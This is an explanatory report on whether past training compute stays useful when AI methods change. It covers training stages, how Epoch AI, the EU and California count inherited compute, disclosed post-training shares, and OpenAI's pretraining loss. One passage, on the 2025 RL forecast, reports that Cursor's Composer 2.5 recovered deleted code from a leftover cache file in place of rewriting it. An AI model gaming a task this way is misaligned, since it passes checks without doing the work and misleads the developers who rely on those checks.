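# Does training compute carry over when AI methods change? New training stages on pretrained models, and clean breaks

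## What it means for training compute to carry over

A large language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time through arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. By a common rule of thumb, which also appears in *Estimation*, the guide to the research organisation Epoch AI's database of models, training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Running the network forward takes about 2 of these, and working out how to correct the weights takes about 4. For the larger version of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights whose main training run covered 5.5 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴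 FLOP.

When methods of building AI change, the compute already used for training may or may not remain useful. In recent years developers have kept their trained language models and added new kinds of training on top. Earlier changes preserved less. When neural networks took over machine translation, for example, developers discarded most of the old systems. Anyone who forecasts the arrival of advanced AI from the compute it will need has to make an assumption about which pattern the next change will follow.

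### Four kinds of training on one set of weights

Take a question from a school worksheet: a shop sells pencils at three for 40 cents, so what do twelve cost?

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns spelling, facts and a fair amount of arithmetic, because all of these help with prediction. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given the pencil question, it may produce "$1.60", or it may produce a question about erasers, since worksheets often continue that way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced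 OpenAI's InstructGPT, attributed this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss but trains the model on questions paired with good answers, such as "Twelve is four groups of three, and 4 × 40 = 160 cents, so $1.60." After enough of these examples, the model responds to a question by answering it. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and had contractors write the answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used about 2.25 million examples, with answers from other models. Sources disagree on how much this stage teaches. *Controllable AI* (2026) treats it mainly as a way to bring out and format abilities the base model already has, whereas Ettinger and colleagues describe it as an efficient way for smaller models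 to acquire strong reasoning.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with a judgment of which answer in each pair is better. Both answers might be $1.60, but one may lay out the steps clearly while the other is muddled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used for InstructGPT, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), used for Olmo 3, adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers who care mostly about reasoning often skip preference training. However, Ettinger and colleagues gained more from later reinforcement learning when they used DPO first.

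Reasoning RL is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and it needs no example answer to imitate. The model produces, say, 16 attempts at the pencil question. A program compares each final answer with 1.60 and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If four attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Olmo 3's version of the algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, so correct attempts score 0.75 and wrong ones score −0.25. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. *What Broke & Why* notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

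The stages don't always come in that order, and some can be skipped. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran reasoning RL directly on a base model, with no SFT first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this raised the share of problems the model solved in one attempt on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the main release DeepSeek alternated between SFT and RL. The boundary between pretraining and post-training has also blurred. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now go through a "midtraining" stage before post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A "base model" today has often already trained on a good deal of the kind of material used in later stages.

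All these recipes pass the model's weights from one stage to the next. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, each stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved weights) that the previous stage produced. A reasoning model is therefore the same list of numbers that pretraining produced, adjusted by further training.

### Inherited, added and from-scratch compute

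Suppose a university lab downloads the Olmo 3 base model and runs reasoning RL on it. The 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into the base model is *inherited compute*, meaning compute used for earlier models whose weights or outputs the new model uses. The compute the lab must still use, given that Olmo 3 exists, is *added compute*. Their sum is the *from-scratch requirement*, the compute a developer with no earlier model would need to take the same route.

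The words "or outputs" matter because a model can benefit from earlier training compute without reusing any weights. Ettinger and colleagues started Olmo 3 from blank weights, but they took its SFT answers from two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and its preference pairs from a strong and a weak member of the Qwen 3 family. Olmo 3 therefore benefited from the compute used to train those four models.

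An experiment on image models in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) shows that whether pruning saves compute can depend on whether the original training is counted. The researchers trained ordinary dense networks, then pruned them into sparse ones, with half or more of the connections removed, using a further 5.6% of the pretraining compute. They calculated that training an equally good sparse network from scratch would take a little over four times as much compute as the pruning run when 50% or 75% of connections were removed. Pruning therefore takes less compute for somebody who already has the dense network. But four times 5.6% is only about 22% of the pretraining compute, so somebody starting with nothing would use far less by training the sparse network directly. The total compute needed to train a dense network and then prune it can thus be much larger than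 the minimum needed to get an equally good sparse network.

### Sunk costs and prerequisites

The claim that compute "carries over" tends to combine three different questions: whether the past spending is a sunk cost that its owner can't recover, whether a newcomer would have to spend it again, and whether it still makes the next system better. OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2 is unusually useful for separating them because the team ran the training twice, although the project is old and has nothing to do with language.

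*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training during which the game, the code and the network kept changing. To avoid starting again after each change, the team converted the old weights into a new network, sometimes of a different size, that played as well as the old one. It called this surgery and did it more than twenty times. The final agent, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions after about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP of training. The team then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and settings. Rerun took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth as much, and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

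The larger amount of compute had already been used by then, and plainly no newcomer with the finished code would have had to repeat it. The old weights helped enormously during the project. By the team's own rough estimate, restarting after every major change would have stretched ten months to forty. By the end, though, the old weights seem to have been a burden, since OpenAI Five levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached. Rerun needed relatively little compute only because the team had learned from the long run which code and settings to use, and Berner and colleagues say explicitly that they could not have trained it first.

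A study can also show that past compute is useful without showing that it is necessary. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) enlarged checkpoints from successive points in a language model's training and gave each the same extra compute budget. The more compute a checkpoint had already received, the better the enlarged model performed. This is good evidence that the earlier compute helped, but it doesn't show how much compute a newcomer would need to match the result, because the comparison model trained from scratch received only the extra budget and wasn't trained until it caught up.

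### Five channels

A new method can reuse weights, data, hardware, know-how, and model-produced labels and judgments from past work. The new model uses something that an earlier training run produced only when it reuses weights, data, or model-produced labels and judgments, so only these carry over training compute itself.

Training compute carries over most directly through a model's weights, which can be reused after some changes of design. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) describes how to use a trained dense network as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into parts, only some of which process any given token.

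Data carries training compute when a model wrote or rewrote it. The corpora used to train the *K2-Horizon* models include roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, all of which depend on the training of the models that generated them. Text written by people also helps a successor, but it carries no training compute.

An older model can supply labels or judgments for training a newer one. To build a reward model for *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained a separate expert model for each field, then used a form of distillation to train a single model to match the experts' output probabilities. The older and newer models can also have different designs. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used an older Atari-playing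 agent to start off a newer one that had a different network and learning algorithm and reused none of the old weights. The new agent needed 50 million frames of play to nearly match what it otherwise reached in 100 million.

Chips and data centres remain usable when training methods change, which makes the next run quicker to start and easier to afford, but that run still requires just as many operations.

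Know-how is harder to classify because developing it takes compute. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that much of a company's computing goes to experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the FLOP used to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements. But once a team has published an improvement, anyone can use it without repeating the experiments. If the owner keeps it secret, a newcomer may have to spend compute on rediscovering it, separately from training the model. Know-how and hardware would both survive even a change of method that made every existing model useless, so the leading companies could keep much of their lead even though none of their training compute carried over.

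### Full carry-over, resets and the cases between

A simple ratio makes the possibilities precise. Fix a level of performance for the new method to reach. Let *I* be the inherited compute, *A* the added compute a developer needs with the old model in hand, and *N* the compute a newcomer would need with the same know-how but no earlier model, by the cheapest route. The old model saves its owner *N* − *A*, and the share of past compute that carries over is

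(*N* − *A*) / *I*

With full carry-over, the newcomer must repeat everything, so *N* = *I* + *A* and the share is 1. In a reset, or clean break, the new method uses none of the trained parts of the old system. If it also uses no outputs of the old models, then *N* = *A* and the share is 0. The share for the pruned image networks is about 0.17, so the dense network's owner saved only a small part of the compute spent on training that network. For OpenAI Five, the share is at most about 0.2 if the whole ten months count as inherited and the target is the agent's final skill. The share can also be negative if old weights hold the new system back.

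*N* is usually missing because finding it requires a second full training run, which developers who already have a working model have little reason to do. An experiment to test whether compute carries over would apply the new method to checkpoints with different amounts of past compute, including none, and continue each run until it reached the same score. If the run with no past compute needed roughly the compute used for pretraining in addition to that of the new stage, past compute would be a prerequisite. If it needed only as much added compute as the other runs, the change would be a reset. Stopping all the runs at an equal compute budget is more common and takes less compute, but it measures only whether past compute helps.

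Developers' choices are even weaker evidence. The base model is already paid for, and often free to download, so it makes sense to start from it if doing so saves anything. Everyone could therefore build on pretrained models whether the share were 1 or 0.05.

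## How databases and laws count compute inherited from a base model

A model's published compute total depends on how far back in the model's history the count goes. Suppose a company called Larch downloads an open base model that another developer pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Larch uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn it into a reasoning model. The fine-tuning examples come from a larger teacher model, which a third company trained with 20 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating them takes another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Larch discards most of them. Larch also uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on experiments and abandoned runs.

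The total could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 38.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on what is counted. Leaving out the base model omits most of the compute behind the new model's abilities. But if ten companies build on the same base and each includes it, a sum over their models counts the same 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP ten times. Generating the synthetic examples didn't change the model's weights, but the model later learned from them, and Larch had to generate the bad examples to get the good ones. The teacher's training mattered too, although everyone else who uses the teacher could add the same 20 × 10²⁵ FLOP to their own totals. The experiments added nothing to the final weights, but without them Larch might not have known which final run to do.

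### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's figure for total training compute includes "pretrained base models used as components", and a separate column lists fine-tuning compute. Larch's model would appear with 11 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first column and 2 × 10²⁵ in the second, so a reader could find the inherited compute by subtracting the second from the first.

That subtraction is often impossible. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's description of its fields, 709 have a named base model and 260 have a figure for fine-tuning compute. Readers can therefore separate inherited from added compute for at most 37% of the models listed as built on another. The column for training time leaves out the time spent on a previously published base model, so anyone who divided Larch's total compute by its training time would greatly overestimate how many chips Larch owns.

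The guide to the database gives no rule for counting the compute used for synthetic data, teacher models or experiments. In a case like Larch's, the missing 1.5 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data is small compared with the other uncertainties, because even the entries that Epoch AI rates most reliable may be off by a factor of three.

### The European Commission's guidelines

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what "cumulative" covers. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

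The general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes the compute used to train any weights the developer reuses, either as a starting point or by merging several models. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, even for samples the developer discards. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count all 100. Developers may leave out the training of a teacher used in distillation, the training of reward models, safety testing, and experiments that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans". For Larch, the count is (9 + 2 + 1.5) × 10²⁵ = 12.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

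Developers may also leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell that data from other public text. This exemption makes sense for text that a company finds on the web, but read literally, it would also let Larch lower its count to 11 × 10²⁵ by putting its own examples online.

A separate rule decides when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Larch's modification took 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 39% of the original, so Larch becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. If Larch published its examples, the figure would drop to 22%, below the threshold,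 even though the model would be the same. A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original compute must instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which here would be about a ninth of the normal one. This rule doesn't apply when the base model's own developer does the extra training, because the guidelines treat everything after the start of the main pretraining run as the same model.

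The one-third criterion may miss important changes. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed an open model's capabilities using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion at first and called it "primarily forward-looking".

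The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes later deadlines for high-risk systems and a new ban on apps that create fake nude images, but lists no change to the compute thresholds. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### California's SB 53

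The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Larch's model comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teachers or experiments.

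The law's duties, however, fall on "frontier developers". To qualify as one, a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the frontier model to meet the threshold. Larch used 2 × 10²⁵, or 3.5 × 10²⁵ with the synthetic data, and the base model's developer used 9 × 10²⁵, so neither meets it. On the most natural reading, then, Larch's model is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. A single company that carried out both stages would have to publish a transparency report before releasing the model. A court might disagree with this reading, because the test for developers refers back to a definition that includes the original run.

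Counsel Stack's May 2026 copy of the California code has the same definitions as the law passed in 2025. These definitions may change soon, because the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). In November 2026 the governor also recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, which are not yet law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

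### One model, six totals

The table lists what each rule expressly includes for Larch's model, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rule | Base model | Fine-tuning and RL | Private synthetic data | Teacher's training | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, developer test | – | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| European Commission, modification test | – | 2 | 1.5 | – | – | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | 9 | 2 | – | – | – | 11 |
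| California, model test | 9 | 2 | – | – | – | 11 |
| European Commission, cumulative | 9 | 2 | 1.5 | – | – | 12.5 |
| Every item | 9 | 2 | 1.5 | 20 | 6 | 38.5 |

The counting rules in use give totals that differ by a factor of six, and counting every item gives 19 times the smallest total. Most of the difference comes from inherited compute. California's developer test roughly measures added compute. For a model that inherits only weights, Epoch AI's total is the inherited compute plus the added compute.

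All of these figures describe how Larch's model was made, not the least compute a newcomer would need to build one as good. Someone who reads 11 × 10²⁵ in a database and concludes that a model this good requires that much compute is implicitly assuming full carry-over.

### Experiments and the companies that copy them

All three counters leave out experiments, which appear to cost companies more than the final training runs. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with all spending on research and development compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute, far more than MiniMax ($141 million) or Z.ai ($216 million).

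The totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched a year of each company's spending with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later, since a company pays for training before it releases the model. They then converted each model's training FLOP into dollars, using the chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed a training run typically achieves (15% to 35% for pretraining) and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much these guesses affected the result. The OpenAI share came from an earlier estimate. Where a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base only once.

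The broad finding looks fairly solid, but the exact shares are less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's reported spending covers only computing services bought from other companies, so its total may be incomplete. The shares also measure dollars, and final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP because experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time.

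A company that copies a published recipe benefits from the compute that went into finding it. Denain and Wu argue that a company behind the frontier can learn from publications and rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or gain confidence from knowing that a result is possible. It should then need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and so is MiniMax's if Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide margins of error.

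MiniMax may also have gained both training compute and know-how from others. Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation. If MiniMax trained on these, it inherited training compute through Claude's outputs, which would have helped even if it had learned nothing about Anthropic's methods. A developer that copies a published recipe gains only know-how, so it can skip the experiments behind the recipe but inherits no training compute. The Commission makes the same distinction when it excludes lessons learnt by humans.

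### Do compute thresholds survive a change of method?

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that a shift away from pretraining weakens laws based on compute thresholds. While larger pretraining runs reliably produced more capable models, regulators could track the chips and energy the runs needed, roughly predict the models' capabilities, and focus on the few companies that could afford such runs. In January 2025, Caputo cited reports, disputed by some even then, that the latest large runs had disappointed the leading labs, and pointed to reasoning models as another source of progress. If capability no longer follows pretraining compute, a dangerous model might stay below the threshold, and regulators might have many more companies to watch. Caputo thought the AI Act's phrase about cumulative compute would cover reasoning models only if regulators stretched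 its meaning quite far.

This argument doesn't need pretraining to have stalled. It is enough that some other method adds a lot of capability for little training compute.

The counting rules address much of this concern. Six months after Caputo wrote, the European Commission did interpret the phrase broadly, and California's definition explicitly includes reinforcement learning. Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore doesn't change a developer's total. Both rules for classifying models also start with the base model's compute, so a small addition to a large base can't bring the model below the threshold. Larch's base was already at nine times the EU's threshold before Larch modified it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, and can change the threshold itself. California's yearly review is weaker because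 it only produces recommendations to the Legislature.

It is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds ignore post-training. It does less to address capability gained per FLOP, the issue raised by the fine-tuning cases from Technology's Legal Edge. Neither law's training count includes the compute a reasoning model uses when it spends longer working on a customer's question. The Commission could fill these gaps through designation, but it first has to know which models to examine, and Caputo suspects that regulators have been relying on a short list of familiar companies.

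Thresholds therefore work better for new training stages on old weights than for methods that don't reuse those weights. Suppose Larch trained a new network from blank weights on the teacher's answers, using 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 0.2 × 10²⁵ to generate the answers. Its EU count would be 0.8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold, because the teacher's 20 × 10²⁵ doesn't count. A model built after a clean break to a method that needed little compute would also fall below the threshold. In both cases, the EU would have to rely on evidence of what the model can do.

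## Compute records of models built on pretrained bases

In 2022, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with less than 2% of the compute it had used to pretrain GPT-3. By 2026, the coding-software company Cursor was using more than five times as much compute on a downloaded base model as the model's developers had used. Few companies publish such figures, and the published figures measure different things.

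### Disclosed shares from 2022 to 2026

Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning for InstructGPT then added 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning added 60, together 1.8% of the pretraining compute.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by running reasoning RL directly on a pretrained base, DeepSeek-V3. It reported that the RL took about 100,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.66 million for pretraining the base. For DeepSeek-V3.2, which adapted existing weights to a form of attention that uses less compute, it put post-training compute at more than 10% of pretraining compute.

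According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company made this coding model by scaling up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained base as its predecessor, Composer 1. Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base. If nearly all of that was RL, Composer 1's RL had already used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL", which includes continued pretraining, so RL alone accounts for less.

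The table also includes Elon Musk's company xAI, which reportedly used similar amounts of compute on pretraining and RL for Grok 4. The report is second-hand, from a forum comment in *tdko's shortform*.

| Model | Date | Added compute relative to the base's pretraining | Total relative to the base | Added share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | early 2022 | 1.8% | 1.02 times | 1.8% |
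| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | 1.04 times | 3.6% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | about 2 times | about 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% | over 1.1 times | over 9% |
| Composer 1.5 | early 2026 | over 100% | over 2 times | over 50% |
| Composer 2.5 | first half of 2026 | about 570% | about 6.7 times | 85% |

If the added compute is 85% of Composer 2.5's total, the base accounts for the other 15%, and the total is about 6.7 times the base's compute (1 ÷ 0.15).

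The last column also puts an upper limit on the compute a base can have saved. A newcomer could always repeat both stages, so the saving is at most the compute that went into the base. That is up to 96% of the from-scratch total for R1-Zero and at most 15% for Composer 2.5. Composer 2.5's later training might still fail without its base, but a developer who had to recreate that base would need at most 18% more compute than the later training alone (100 ÷ 85). R1-Zero's developers would have needed about 28 times as much compute as they added.

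The figures in the table don't support a trend line. DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 is far lower than the one for Grok 4, which came out five months earlier. Kourabi and Patel, analysts at the research company SemiAnalysis, estimate in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that post-training took about 5% as much compute as pretraining at Alibaba's Qwen, and probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. Companies also choose what to disclose, and a company that used very little compute for post-training would have less reason to publicize it. Cursor uses the 85% figure to present Composer 2.5 as mostly its own work, though Cursor started from a model that any competitor can download.

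Outside estimates can also be far off. Before DeepSeek disclosed its chip-hours, Epoch AI relied on an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's reinforcement learning, about 20% of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 chip-hours for all of R1, including the R1-Zero run. Even at the chip's top 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, those hours could yield only 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and at a more typical 30% of top speed they yield 1.6 × 10²³, or about 5% of V3's pretraining. The estimate was therefore probably three or four times too high. Even the chip-hour figure may overstate RL's share of the arithmetic, because much of RL consists of generating text, which tends to use chips less fully than pretraining does.

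When a model's RL compute is very small relative to its pretraining compute, the model may have inherited compute from another model. Epoch AI estimated the RL compute for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from 90 training steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At a guessed 10,000 tokens per attempt, the total is about 460 million tokens and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. The RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1%. Both models scored well, but both had first undergone supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models, o3-mini for Microsoft's and DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia's. Neither percentage includes the RL compute used to train those other models.

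### The 2025 forecast for reasoning RL

When reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning was new, it used so little compute that developers could scale it up quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on the RL stage instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute, a figure that almost certainly refers to reasoning RL.

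In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Those runs then used somewhat more than 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

The starting point has a fairly small effect on when RL compute catches up with the frontier. Suppose RL compute grows tenfold every four months while frontier compute grows fourfold a year. If the frontier starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, RL catches up in about 11 months from a start of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 14 months from the 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP implied by DeepSeek's chip-hours.

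If the account of Grok 4 is right, one leading developer reached parity between RL and pretraining within about two months. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, so an even split would put RL at about $250 million, compared with about $1 million in its estimate for R1. Composer 1.5 is weaker support for the forecast. RL used more compute than pretraining in that model, but the forecast was about the largest training runs in the world, and a base can be much smaller than those. DeepSeek, at just over 10%, was still well short of parity at the end of the year.

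No leading lab has published a series of RL compute figures that would test the predicted slowdown. Cursor did run into one obstacle that Epoch AI named, a shortage of suitable problems. During RL, Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training tasks, and a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor therefore selected and created harder tasks as training went on, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rewrite it so that the program's tests pass. Once, the model instead found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. Creating tasks can therefore keep RL growing, but developers then have to check what the model learned from them.

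### One base for o1, o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI appears to have relied on post-training for longer than its competitors. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same base, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. They say Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from larger pretraining runs over the same period, while OpenAI had trouble with pretraining. They seem well informed, but they don't give their evidence about the base.

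GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model that OpenAI had released in February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the relative returns on pretraining and post-training. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimated that new reasoning methods could let them cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training give about the same result as $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer kind, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

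This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked the time. RL on a larger model takes more compute per attempt, and so do the experiments needed to make it work. OpenAI also had too little suitable training data, and Anthropic was beating it at coding, so OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

If that is right, OpenAI did not build GPT-5 on GPT-4.5, its model with the most pretraining compute, because a smaller base that took less compute to experiment on was more useful. GPT-4.5 might still have generated training data for the smaller model. Epoch AI raises that possibility for large models in general, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it happened here.

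Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, despite the smaller training run. It also expected the reduction in training compute to be temporary. When post-training was a hundredth of the total, tripling it barely raised training compute, but once it made up most of the total, tripling it would nearly triple the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which fits the prediction but doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used.

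### The return to pretraining

Cursor began training its own model from scratch even though its post-training was producing good results. When it released Composer 2.5, it announced a much larger model, to be trained with ten times as much total compute in partnership with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm and the successor to xAI. If that means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, the new model would use about 67 times as much as Kimi K2.5.

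That model was very probably Grok 4.5. In June 2026, SpaceX announced that it was buying Cursor. The next day, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported a talk in which Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described a general-purpose model with 1.5 trillion weights, trained from scratch on more than 100,000 chips and due within weeks (*刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹*, 2026). On 7 July, *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5* (鲍) cited a leaked memo that said the companies had delayed their joint model to make it more efficient and might release it that week. Two days later, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) described Grok 4.5 as the first model SpaceXAI had trained with Cursor. The timing and partners match, but none of these reports explicitly identifies Grok 4.5 as the model Cursor had announced.

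*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a more direct record of what happened to OpenAI's base models. It reports their log-perplexity since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss averaged over the tokens of a text, in this case code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that the many methods in modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining, and that progress in pretraining is therefore what to watch.

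According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

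The slow period was even flatter than the first line suggests. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes OpenAI's progress over those years almost entirely to post-training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. This pattern supports what Kourabi and Patel reported ten months earlier, although several new bases of similar quality could also produce a flat line.

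Part of the flatness might come from how loss is measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 910 over 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.91. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens and the total stays at 910, the average rises to 1.01, even though the model predicts the file equally well. This could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it wouldn't explain why the loss stayed flat afterwards if later models kept the new tokenizer. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test text is small.

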